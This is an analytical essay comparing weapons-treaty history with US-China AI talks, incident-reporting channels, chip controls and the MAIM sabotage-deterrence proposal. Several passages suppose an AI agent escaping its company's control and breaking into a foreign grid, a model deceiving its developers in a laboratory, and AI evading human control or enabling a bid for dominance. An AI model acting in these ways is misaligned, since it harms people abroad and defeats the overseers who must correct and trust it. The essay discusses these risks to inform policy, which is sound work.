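In 2017 inspectors confirmed the destruction of Russia's entire declared stockpile of chemical weapons. Five months later, in March 2018, someone used a nerve agent to try to murder Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Soviet scientists had developed that type of agent in secret. A woman who later came into contact with the poison died. A British public inquiry concluded in 2025 that President Putin had authorised the operation. In 2020 a nerve agent of the same family nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia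 denied responsibility for both poisonings.

In November 2019, members agreed to add these agents to the treaty's lists of chemicals, the first change to the lists since 1993. Russia made one of the two proposals they adopted. Russia and the West kept doing some of the work of maintaining the treaty even while accusing each other of breaking or abusing it.

No country has requested a challenge inspection, partly because a search that finds nothing can discredit the accuser. Suppose Britain were 90 percent sure that a particular Russian laboratory held a forbidden agent, and inspectors had a 30 percent chance of finding a small hidden sample. A clean report should lower Britain's confidence only to about 86 percent, but Russia would present it as proof of innocence. A request could also prompt Russia to demand a search of a British laboratory. Challenge inspections may still deter large violations,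 which are harder to clear away in a few days, but their record provides no direct evidence that they do.

### What the comparison supports

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of weapons. This contrast appears to be a strong argument for joint maintenance, but inspections are not the only difference between the two treaties.

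Chemical arsenals usually involve large stocks and industrial plants. Biological weapons are easier to develop, move and conceal, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2023), and the laboratories that develop them can also do medical work. An inspectorate as large as the OPCW would therefore have found less if it had inspected for biological weapons.

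Chemical and biological weapons also differed in military value. By 1993 the superpowers saw their chemical stocks as a burden, so giving them up was easier than it would have been in 1972. Soviet leaders, however, expected biological weapons to become more useful. A treaty banning the weapon that states most wanted to keep would have been less likely to succeed, with or without inspectors.

The two treaties also date from different periods. In 1972 the Soviet Union allowed hardly any foreign inspectors on its territory. By 1993 it had dissolved, after admitting American inspectors under the missile treaty of 1987. Timing cannot explain everything, because in the 1990s Russia kept foreigners out of its military biological laboratories even as it joined a chemical treaty that put foreign inspectors inside its destruction plants. The nature of the weapons, or what Russia still had to hide,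 probably accounts for much of that difference.

In 1969, Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, partly because a biological ban seemed possible without strict verification. The negotiators' view of the weapons thus helped determine which treaty got inspectors, so comparing the treaties' outcomes cannot isolate the inspectors' effect.

Routine inspections did not uncover the violations in the Soviet Union, Syria, Russia or Libya. An accident and a defector exposed the Soviet biological programme. Attacks on civilians and the fall of the government exposed Syria's hidden chemical weapons, and an attempted murder exposed chemical agents that Russia had not declared. Libya declared some of its chemical stocks in 2004, but the rest came to light only after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011.

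Inspectors made more difference after an incident. The argument over Sverdlovsk took thirteen years to settle, whereas the OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the Salisbury poison in 39 days. But Britain controlled the scene in Salisbury, while the Soviet Union kept outsiders away from Sverdlovsk in 1979. Khan Shaykhun is a better comparison, because the OPCW confirmed the use of sarin there within three months without visiting the town. Russia still rejected the findings, but with a trusted laboratory, other governments no longer have to rely on the accuser's word.

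The Soviet germ weapons programme was probably the worst case of cheating in the history of arms control, and sceptics can cite it as proof that honest countries disarm while others cheat. But the treaty did not disarm the United States, because Nixon had renounced the weapons more than two years before signing it. The treaty may have made Western governments less watchful, and American spending on defences against germ weapons fell during the 1970s. Still, the Soviet Union gained no visible advantage from its weapons, since the United States could answer an attack with nuclear ones.

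CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) argues that the biological treaty deserves much of the credit for keeping such weapons less common than many commentators had feared. As far as anyone can tell, the weapons never did become that common, but the treaty's effect is hard to establish because few governments seem to have wanted them badly.

### Talks on strengthening the biological ban

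The biological convention has had some maintenance since it came into force. Since the late 1980s, members have been expected to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and on disease outbreaks, but many do not. Of the treaty's 18 members in the Middle East, only eight sent reports in at least three of the five years to 2023, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit. The unit began work in 2007 with three people, and in 2022 the members agreed to add a fourth.

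At the same 2022 conference, they created a working group on verification, scientific advice and assistance for poorer members, breaking a deadlock that had lasted since the protocol failed. The group had 60 days of formal talks over four years and had to decide by consensus. By the end of August 2026, its members had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report, though agreement on each part is provisional until they accept the whole.

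Much of the remaining dispute is about trade. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some countries want to be able to challenge refusals to export biological equipment to them, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves. Members also disagree about whether every verification measure must be legally binding and whether future bodies should need consensus to act. CBW Events reports that most delegations broadly support the draft and that Iran and Russia have been the main objectors, though the United States also resisted several passages in August.

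Keeping the talks going has been difficult. In February, CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) observed that only a handful of the diplomats who had taken part in earlier efforts to explain scientific advice to delegations were still present, because the others had moved to other posts. The treaty's annual meeting in December 2025 could not agree on a programme of work, according to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office.

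The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told delegates that AI and advances in biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to develop and urged them to agree on the report that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. An agreed report would go to the treaty's review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement the process risked "imploding". The draft report would create new bodies for scientific advice and assistance, but it leaves verification to another working group and provides for no inspectors.

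## Talks on AI between the United States and China

The United States and China have not agreed to any limit on AI comparable to the bans on biological and chemical weapons. Their leaders have made one joint commitment on AI, which concerns nuclear weapons. Officials have also promised regular talks and a channel for reporting incidents, which would be a form of deconfliction.

| Meeting | What the two governments agreed | What only one government reported |
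|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing specific | Each side's complaints about the other |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing important |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To open a government dialogue on AI, settled after the summit | Nothing specific |
| Washington, September 2026 | To hold the next round in or by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents | United States: both sides will call AI "super intelligence" |
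| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No specific rule on AI | United States: humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese complained about American restrictions, which by then included a ban on selling China the best AI chips. The two sides issued no joint statement, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

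The presidents went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when both governments reported that they had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe the agreement as also keeping AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but the published sentence covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would allow software to search radar data for signs of an attack, or even to recommend a strike, as long as a person made the final decision. A president with ten minutes to decide might have little information besides that recommendation.

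This was a shallow commitment by the standard of Downs and colleagues. The United States had already announced a similar policy for its own forces in 2022, and neither country had much reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. But a state that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might want to automate its retaliation, as Soviet engineers partly did in the 1980s. Satellites could not detect this, because the change would be in software.

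### Three summits in 2026

AI hardly featured in the public results of President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists agreements on aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. The governments also created a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods", a phrase that seems to exclude AI and advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. After the summit, however, they agreed to open a dialogue on AI. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the meeting with making discussion of the subject more pragmatic.

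On 24 September China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had run the earlier Geneva meeting, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was also negotiating over tariffs, led the American side in this dialogue.

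Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then announced the AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. In its text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, and promises the next exchange "by November 2026". In its list, given in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), China uses "AI" and promises the exchange "in November 2026".

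*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the American term. Nothing in the Chinese list supports this. The term could matter in a later agreement, because a rule about "super intelligence" might apply to every chatbot or only to AI that far exceeds the best humans.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the speech and adds that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Also on 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that there had been conversations "at a technical level" but that he had nothing to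 announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish such guardrails but did not specify any. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records no agreement on AI. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to communicate more about the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control".

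On CNBC the next day, Bessent announced a more specific agreement. He first said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both versions, which have different consequences. Many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a crew might react too slowly. If AI controlled such a gun, the first version would seem to forbid firing it without a human decision, while the second probably would not.

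Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen pledge would work. In 2024 the two governments published the same commitment, so each could hold the other to it. China could fairly answer a complaint about the Shenzhen pledge by saying it never published one.

Russia may join a narrower commitment. On 11 November, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that the three countries were discussing a mutual promise to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. Negotiators preparing for the three leaders' summit in Shenzhen had turned to the subject after Ukraine and North Korea largely dropped off the agenda. The outcome of the proposal is unclear. In their declaration on nuclear war, the leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, which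 would be a natural place to continue the discussion. Russia's participation would be new, since it was not part of the 2024 commitment.

It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue held its promised November round. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) advertised a public discussion, scheduled for 23 November, of the next steps. Neither government is known to have announced a round since then, but officials may have met quietly. Under the American wording, the technical conversations Rubio described might count as a round. The Incidents at Sea Agreement survived several missed reviews, but those navies already had rules to follow between meetings. Meetings matter more for the AI dialogue because it has not produced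 any rules yet.

### What would trigger the incident channel

If an American company lost control of an AI agent and it broke into the computers of a Chinese electricity grid, China might take this for an attack by the US government. A prompt warning could stop China from retaliating. Bessent has said that each side should be able to send warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. But according to EconoTimes, it is unclear from public statements who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would qualify.

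The joint projects that Bucknall and colleagues consider include a shared definition of an AI incident. Reporting rules would also have to specify how serious an incident must be before a government reports it, what details the government must give and who receives them.

Governments would probably send the warnings that serve their interests. In the example, the United States would want China to know the truth, just as Russia kept sending notices of missile launches after it stopped sharing data on its nuclear forces. The United States would have much less reason to report a model that had deceived its developers inside a laboratory and harmed nobody abroad. A report could reveal what the model could do and how the company had failed to control it, while the government would lose little by staying silent. Governments may therefore use the channel to warn each other about accidents that have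 already affected another country but rarely about near misses, even though other developers could learn more from the near misses.

The other side also has to believe the warning. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could claim it was an accident once the victim discovered it. A warning is more convincing if it arrives before the victim notices the attack, since most attackers want to stay hidden. To send one in time, officials would need to hear from the company within hours and reach someone in the other capital who is willing to answer. China was unwilling to answer after the balloon incident of 2023.

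### Competition over chips and models

The summits did not slow the competition. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which let them use chips they could not import. The new rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. It requires a licence for chips in these data centres if the centre supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

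China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, under licence. Bessent said China had ordered few of them while it tried to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind.

China has also drafted export controls. The list it proposed on 16 October covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad, but not when foreigners use one through a website or an app. They exempt technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. China's commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future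 of Chinese AI* (2026).

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a separate forum, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai. The project now includes 29 countries. China can use it to promote AI rules and offer help to poorer countries without American consent.

Neither government has promised to stop competing, so none of this breaks an agreement, but it makes cooperation on safety harder. The country in the lead will hesitate to share anything that helps its rival catch up, and the other may suspect that safety rules are meant to keep it behind. Bessent gave China some reason for suspicion when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip rules to test the improvement in relations.

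### Safety work in parallel

Cooperation may still be possible if it requires very little of either country. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably unachievable for now. Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other does. The most important decisions would be domestic. Talks would help each country make better decisions by letting the two share warnings about new threats and methods for detecting dangerous AI abilities, such as helping to design a new disease or evading human control.

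American researchers have worked on the safety of frontier AI for longer, while Chinese officials have four years of experience requiring companies to register and test their models. Sheehan does not want the United States to copy China's rules, many of which serve censorship, but he thinks Americans could learn from how China applies them.

Some safety methods also make a model more capable. Sheehan weighs the two effects against each other, and argues that a technique that would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable should probably be shared even with an adversary. When a technique would add more capability relative to safety, officials could discuss general approaches instead of technical details.

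Nobody has a reason to cheat on this arrangement, because nobody promises to do anything against their own interests. For the same reason, Downs and colleagues would call it shallow. Sheehan's best argument for government talks is that they can also change what each side believes about the other. Without information about the other country, leaders in both will assume that it is ignoring safety to win the race.

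In a stag hunt, such a belief can be enough to start a race that neither side wants. But words alone should not change that belief. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out that each player in this game wants the other to show restraint, whatever it plans to do itself, so even a state that intends to race will promise to be careful. Sheehan agrees that Americans could not simply accept a Chinese official's word. However, detailed technical discussion can reveal whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, and serious thought is harder to fake than a promise.

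We can work out how much difference this might make. Suppose American officials think there is a 40 percent chance that China is testing its models carefully. In the stag hunt from the first section, restraint makes sense only if that chance is at least 50 percent. The Americans then hold a technical discussion, and the Chinese side seems well informed. A government that tests carefully would give that impression 90 percent of the time.

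| Chance that a careless government would seem equally well informed | American confidence after the discussion | Enough for restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | yes |
| 50% | 55% | yes |
| 80% | 43% | no |

The discussion is useful only if a careless government would find it hard to bluff, which may depend on who attends. Engineers who have run the tests could ask each other about failed experiments and odd results, while diplomats reading from prepared notes would learn much less. Sheehan acknowledges that even a well-informed government may decide not to act on what it knows.

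Parallel work would probably not be enough if safety required major sacrifices. A government might delay a powerful model by a year only if its rival did too, and it would then need a commitment it could verify. Sheehan accepts that parallel work may not be enough, and would treat any binding agreement as a bonus.

### Which research rivals could share

Joint technical work goes further, because researchers from both countries would build something together. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks: the work might make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give a rival the chance to do damage. The table shows how these risks apply to three areas of research.

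| Risk | Ways to verify claims about AI | Shared protocols and standards | Shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More powerful AI everywhere | Low if the method only confirms what developers already know | Low if experts write down established practice | Higher, because the same tools can serve other research |
| A rival catches up | Possible if a check reveals new facts about a model | Minimal where both sides have the same knowledge | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system |
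| Secrets leak | Inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive subjects | Possible if the work builds on national systems |
| A rival does damage | It could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Little direct danger, though states may bend standards to suit themselves | It could misuse computing power or tamper with software |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that cooperation is easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure or evaluations. Evaluations, which test what a model can do, can be sensitive because testing whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons may involve secret knowledge about those weapons. Bucknall and colleagues do not conclude that rivals should avoid the harder areas.

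This ranking is awkward for the official dialogue because Bessent hopes to exchange methods for testing models, and Sheehan considers such an exchange one of the most valuable things the talks could produce. But the conflict is limited, because officials could agree on how often to test, who should review the results and what should happen if a model fails without showing each other the test questions. They would then be working on protocols, though they would learn less about whether the other side's tests were any good.

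Verification research has a similar problem. Scientists can safely develop a method for measuring how much compute a company used to train a model, but using it in a real data centre brings back the transparency–security trade-off, because inspectors may see things the owner wants to hide. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws, so that neither side could easily hide a way to cheat.

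Contact between researchers is already common. Americans write more papers with Chinese colleagues than with researchers from any other country, and China has been the largest foreign partner in American AI safety research since 2017, according to the same study. Most American safety papers, however, have no foreign co-authors. Cooperation can also speed up AI development. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced residual networks, a design that made it much easier to train neural networks with many layers.

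Rivals have sometimes given away safety technology without a joint project. Bucknall and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The Americans could explain the early locks without revealing how their warheads worked, and an accidental Soviet launch would have threatened the United States too. AI safety methods may be harder to separate from the models they protect.

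### Nuclear security after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, it left nuclear weapons in four countries and bomb material in poorly guarded buildings. In response, the US Congress created a programme in late 1991, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that paid for former Soviet states to secure or dismantle their weapons. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their nuclear warheads to Russia.

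The two countries' weapons laboratories also worked together directly. In February 1992 the director of Los Alamos, Siegfried Hecker, visited the Russian town where Soviet scientists had designed their first bomb. Scientists who had spent their careers designing weapons against each other began joint experiments in physics. They later worked on fences, radiation detectors and better records of bomb material, since thefts can go unnoticed if nobody knows how much material was there. In a separate deal, Russia turned 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from weapons into fuel for American power stations by 2013.

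Secrecy limited the work from the start. Americans wanted to see the buildings they were paying to protect, but Russia kept them out of some of its most sensitive sites. As its economy recovered, Russia also grew tired of being treated as a country that needed help. In 2013 the two governments replaced their original agreement with a narrower one. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the US Department of Energy restricted contacts between the laboratories, and that December Russia told the Americans that most joint security work at its nuclear sites would end. In 2016 Russia suspended an agreement on nuclear research.

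When the programme collapsed, both countries still had an interest in keeping bomb material away from terrorists. That shared interest was not enough to preserve the joint work, which supports the claim that cooperation needs maintenance. But other interests had changed. Russia no longer needed the money, and both governments had become less willing to let their scientists meet. It is hard to know whether security at the sites then got worse, because the Americans who could have checked had left. Russia could maintain the new fences and detectors by itself, so some benefits may have outlasted the cooperation.

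American and Russian cooperation on weapons in the 1990s is only a partial precedent for AI. Russia was poor, the United States was not racing it to build better weapons, and much of the work consisted of guarding or destroying old ones. American and Chinese companies are competing to build new systems, and neither country needs the other's money. A closer comparison may be 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear tests, because both still had active weapons programmes and had to protect their designs.

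### Empty talk or a lever on chips

Sceptics can point out that two and a half years of diplomacy have produced no limit on AI. The 2024 commitment required little change from either side, and the main record of the 2026 military pledge is an interview with an American minister. Frequent meetings offer little protection when interests diverge, as the Soviet Union showed when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961. Talks could even do harm if a rival learned useful techniques from them, or if they led politicians to think that somebody was dealing with the danger.

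Supporters can reply that early talks often seem to achieve little. More than four years passed between the American proposal for talks on incidents at sea and the signing of the agreement. Sheehan's version of the dialogue also does not depend on a treaty, so the lack of one does not show that it has failed. A fairer test would be whether companies or regulators in either country have changed a safety practice because of something they learned from the other country. No example is publicly known, though officials might keep one secret.

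The other suspicion is that China wants the talks mainly to loosen American chip controls. Chinese officials brought up American restrictions in Geneva. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan, so it has been willing to withhold safety talks to gain leverage on another issue. Placing the AI dialogue inside the trade consultations makes it easier to propose exchanging cooperation on AI safety for looser chip controls.

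Sheehan argues that the United States should refuse to trade chip controls for safety commitments, and should walk away if Chinese officials want to discuss only chips. His reasoning is that making AI safe requires continuous effort on a changing problem, and a government that did it only as a concession would do it badly. This is persuasive for research and testing, where outsiders cannot easily judge the quality of the work, but less persuasive for a commitment that others could check, such as letting inspectors count the chips in a data centre. Even a reluctant government could carry that out well, so chip controls might be worth trading for it.

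If China has been using the AI talks as leverage, it has gained little so far. The United States tightened its chip rules just before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi still called for closer communication on AI safety. But the two governments had not yet settled their tariff cuts or the future of their trade truce, which they expected to discuss when Trump and Xi met in Miami in mid-December. China therefore had other reasons to avoid a quarrel in November, so its behaviour after the trade talks will be better evidence of what it wants from the AI dialogue.

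## Deterring AI races by the threat of sabotage

Talks between the United States and China have produced no limit on building more capable AI. Some American writers think fear of sabotage could produce one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that any state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which an attack by either side would bring a devastating reply. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and at the time of the paper Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models.

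### From a feared monopoly to a standoff

"Superintelligence" here means AI far more capable than the best humans, a narrower meaning than the US administration now gives the word.

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could answer them, and might find a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces.
2. A state in a hurry might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.
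3. Large AI projects are hard to protect. The data centres are big and visible, and putting one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one.
4. Rivals will therefore disable a threatening project before it is finished.
5. Because every state can foresee this, none will make an all-out bid for dominance.

A nuclear-armed government could try to convince its enemy that its missiles were only for defence. The second step rules out a similar approach to AI, because good intentions would not reassure a rival that fears an accident.

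Hendrycks and colleagues expect the bid for dominance to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace.

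In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such a gap would open. They estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025 and thought it could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. One of the MAIM authors agreed, in a reply beneath their essay, that both sides would have less reason for sabotage if they were confident the gap would stay small. So the first step of the argument depends on how suddenly AI improves, which nobody knows.

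### A default that needs upkeep

Hendrycks and colleagues make two claims about how the standoff would last. They call it the default, which needs no long treaty negotiations as long as states recognise the situation they are in. They also say that nuclear deterrence "demanded deliberate maintenance", citing the ABM Treaty, and that states should not leave the AI version to chance either. They propose several kinds of maintenance:

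| Measure | Purpose | Could a state do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed escalation steps, from spying up to open attack | Keeps either side from mistaking limited sabotage for the start of a war | No |
| No fortified data centres | Leaves every large project exposed | Yes, but it would want the same from its rival |
| Remote sites for large data centres | Keeps cities out of any attack | Yes |
| Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether the owner is complying | Reduces reliance on spies | No |
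| Ways to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services | Spares data centres that only run consumer products | Only in part |
| Controls on chip smuggling | Keeps advanced chips from terrorists and reckless governments | Only in part |

The two claims do not contradict each other, because an arrangement can arise without any help and still decay, as the informal sharing of shortwave frequencies did once the band filled up. But the claims are hard to reconcile on fortification. If protecting a data centre is as slow and expensive as the third step assumes, states will leave their projects exposed anyway, and an agreement not to fortify them adds little. If protection is cheap enough to be tempting, exposure is not the default. The agreement still has a modest use because, as the paper replies, even a rumour of fortification could cause alarm, so a formal understanding would be reassuring.

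A better way to reconcile them is to apply them to different periods. In the reply to Wildeford and Delaney, the MAIM author described today's projects as exposed because they need vast amounts of computing power in a few places. If future projects need less, or companies learn to protect them, the author recommended that states work to keep them exposed, for instance by agreeing to concentrate their computing anyway. This position is coherent but demanding. The leading AI powers would have to stay easy to attack just as technology made it easier to hide. They would also have to keep terrorists from stealing their models, as the same paper urges, without shutting out each other's spies.

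The first claim has also changed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes the default as "unstructured preemption", which the proposed measures would turn into a more stable form of deterrence. The claims are now consistent, because states attack each other's projects by default and the measures would restrain them. But states would have to build this standoff, whereas before it was supposed to arise by itself and need only occasional repair.

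There is little public sign of either version. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) asked why, if states had such strong reasons to make threats or carry out sabotage, the world was not already seeing either, beyond export controls. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian group that wants an international halt to frontier AI development.) No government is publicly known to have threatened a rival's AI project since then, although several leading companies say they plan to automate their research. Sabotage could be happening in secret, and governments may think the dangerous stage is still some way off. But if the standoff requires only that states recognise their situation, they do not seem to have recognised it yet.

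Martin and Kelly (2026) make a simpler case in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Even if they are right about the payoffs, each country may race if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.

### Whether rivals could see the red line

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it and the threatening side can tell when that has happened. Hendrycks has proposed that the trigger, or red line, be thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this comes too late. By then a rival might have very little time to respond, and some people expect recursive AI improvement to move too fast for any response. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

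Drawing the line earlier creates other problems. A model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too, so a rule against dangerous projects would also catch commercial ones. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model can gain abilities after its main training is over. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

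In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says it is handing a growing share of its development work to AI but has not reached full autonomy. Because this shift can be gradual, a rival that wanted to intervene would have to decide how much automation was enough to justify acting.

Jason Ross Arnold raised more difficulties in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms, which are harder to observe, may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors. Rivals would also have to watch a dozen or more American laboratories that work on frontier AI, some at several sites. And a spy watching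 for a dangerous project looks the same as one stealing secrets to get ahead.

Poor information could lead a government to miss a real bid for dominance or to attack a harmless project. As a hypothetical example, if there were a 5 percent chance that a rival starts a dangerous project in a given year, and intelligence agencies would notice it 80 percent of the time, there would be a 1 percent chance each year that a dangerous project starts and goes unnoticed.

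| Chance of a false alarm in a harmless year | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30% |
| 3% | 58% |
| 1% | 81% |

A government that thought being dominated was ten times worse than attacking by mistake would attack after any alarm with more than about a 9 percent chance of being genuine. It would therefore attack in the first row, even though seven in ten alarms would be false. Its rival could work this out and might hide its projects or strike first.

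Inspections could move both states from the first row to the last, which is a good reason for joint maintenance, but they would be hard to start. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to detect. It would have to threaten other targets, such as ordinary data centres or property unrelated to AI, and its rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

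Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. States could clarify their red lines through regular talks, and early, limited sabotage could show a rival that it had crossed one. They also think that, on most projections, a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

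This answers the problem of vague thresholds better than the problem of thresholds that can be crossed unseen. If a cyberattack blacked out half of the United States, everyone would know that something terrible had happened, even if nobody had defined the threshold, but a recursion might look from outside like a busy data centre.

### What one outside team could see

A 2026 assessment gives some idea of how hard it would be to monitor a rival's AI progress. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as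 fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance.

That estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis of the test results, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

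Someone relying on public information would have known less about how fast AI research was accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be read as showing no lasting change of pace, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in a confidential version was just below double, and the company added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

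So people with months of access and the company's help could not be sure whether it had passed a line that the company had drawn for itself. A foreign intelligence service would not get that help, though it might steal documents that METR could not publish. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly answer that their red line is easier to observe than a rate of progress, since either humans are directing the research or they are not. That is true when humans direct all of the research or none of it, but for most of the transition they would direct some of it.

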